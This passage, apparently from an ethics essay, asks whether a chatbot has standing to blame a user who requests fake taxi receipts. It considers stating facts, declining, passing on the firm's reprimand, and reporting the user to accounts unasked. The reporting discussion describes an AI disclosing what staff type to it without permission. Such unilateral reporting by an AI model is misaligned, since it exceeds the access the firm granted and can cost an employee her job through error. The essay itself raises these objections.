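Much of what we might want from the chatbot doesn't depend on whether it has standing to rebuke a person. The table lists what it could do when Ana asks for the receipts.

| What the chatbot does | Does it need standing to blame her? | What it does need |
|---|---|---|
| States that the rides never took place | No | Accuracy, and someone who will answer for it |
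| Warns her that accounts will check | No | Accuracy, and someone who will answer for it |
| Declines to make the receipts | No | A reason she can understand, and a way to correct mistakes |
| Reports her request to accounts unasked | No | Permission from the firm, and a person who checks the report |
| Passes on the firm's reprimand | The firm needs it | The firm's approval of the wording |
| Demands that she feel ashamed, in its own name | Yes | To be a moral agent, on most of the views above |

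Declining is the easiest case. Ana has no right to the chatbot's help with fraud, so refusing takes nothing from her. By saying "I can't make receipts for journeys that didn't happen", the chatbot gives her the reason and avoids the implied approval that worried Zhu and colleagues. It leaves out only the demand for shame, the one part of a rebuke that needs standing.

Reporting Ana is more serious, because she could lose her job. The colleague who pads his own claims could report her to the accounts department without having standing to blame her, and so could the chatbot. Other objections apply to a machine that reports people on its own initiative. The chatbot may be wrong about Ana, who might have wanted sample receipts for a training course. It may also have no permission to pass on what staff type into it. A developer might forbid its model to report people for either reason. The risk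 of error would become a weaker reason as the model became more accurate, but the model would still need permission to pass on what staff typed. And if Sparrow and Flenady are right, the report isn't anybody's testimony until a person looks into it and is prepared to vouch for it.

A firm can reprimand an employee, Ana, through a chatbot just as it can through a letter. She can't dismiss the reprimand by saying that a machine has no standing, because the firm is the one reproaching her. She can still ask who wrote the words. If the firm approved them, she has to answer. If her manager added a line about being ashamed without the firm's approval, Ana can ignore that line, just as she could if the manager said it in person.
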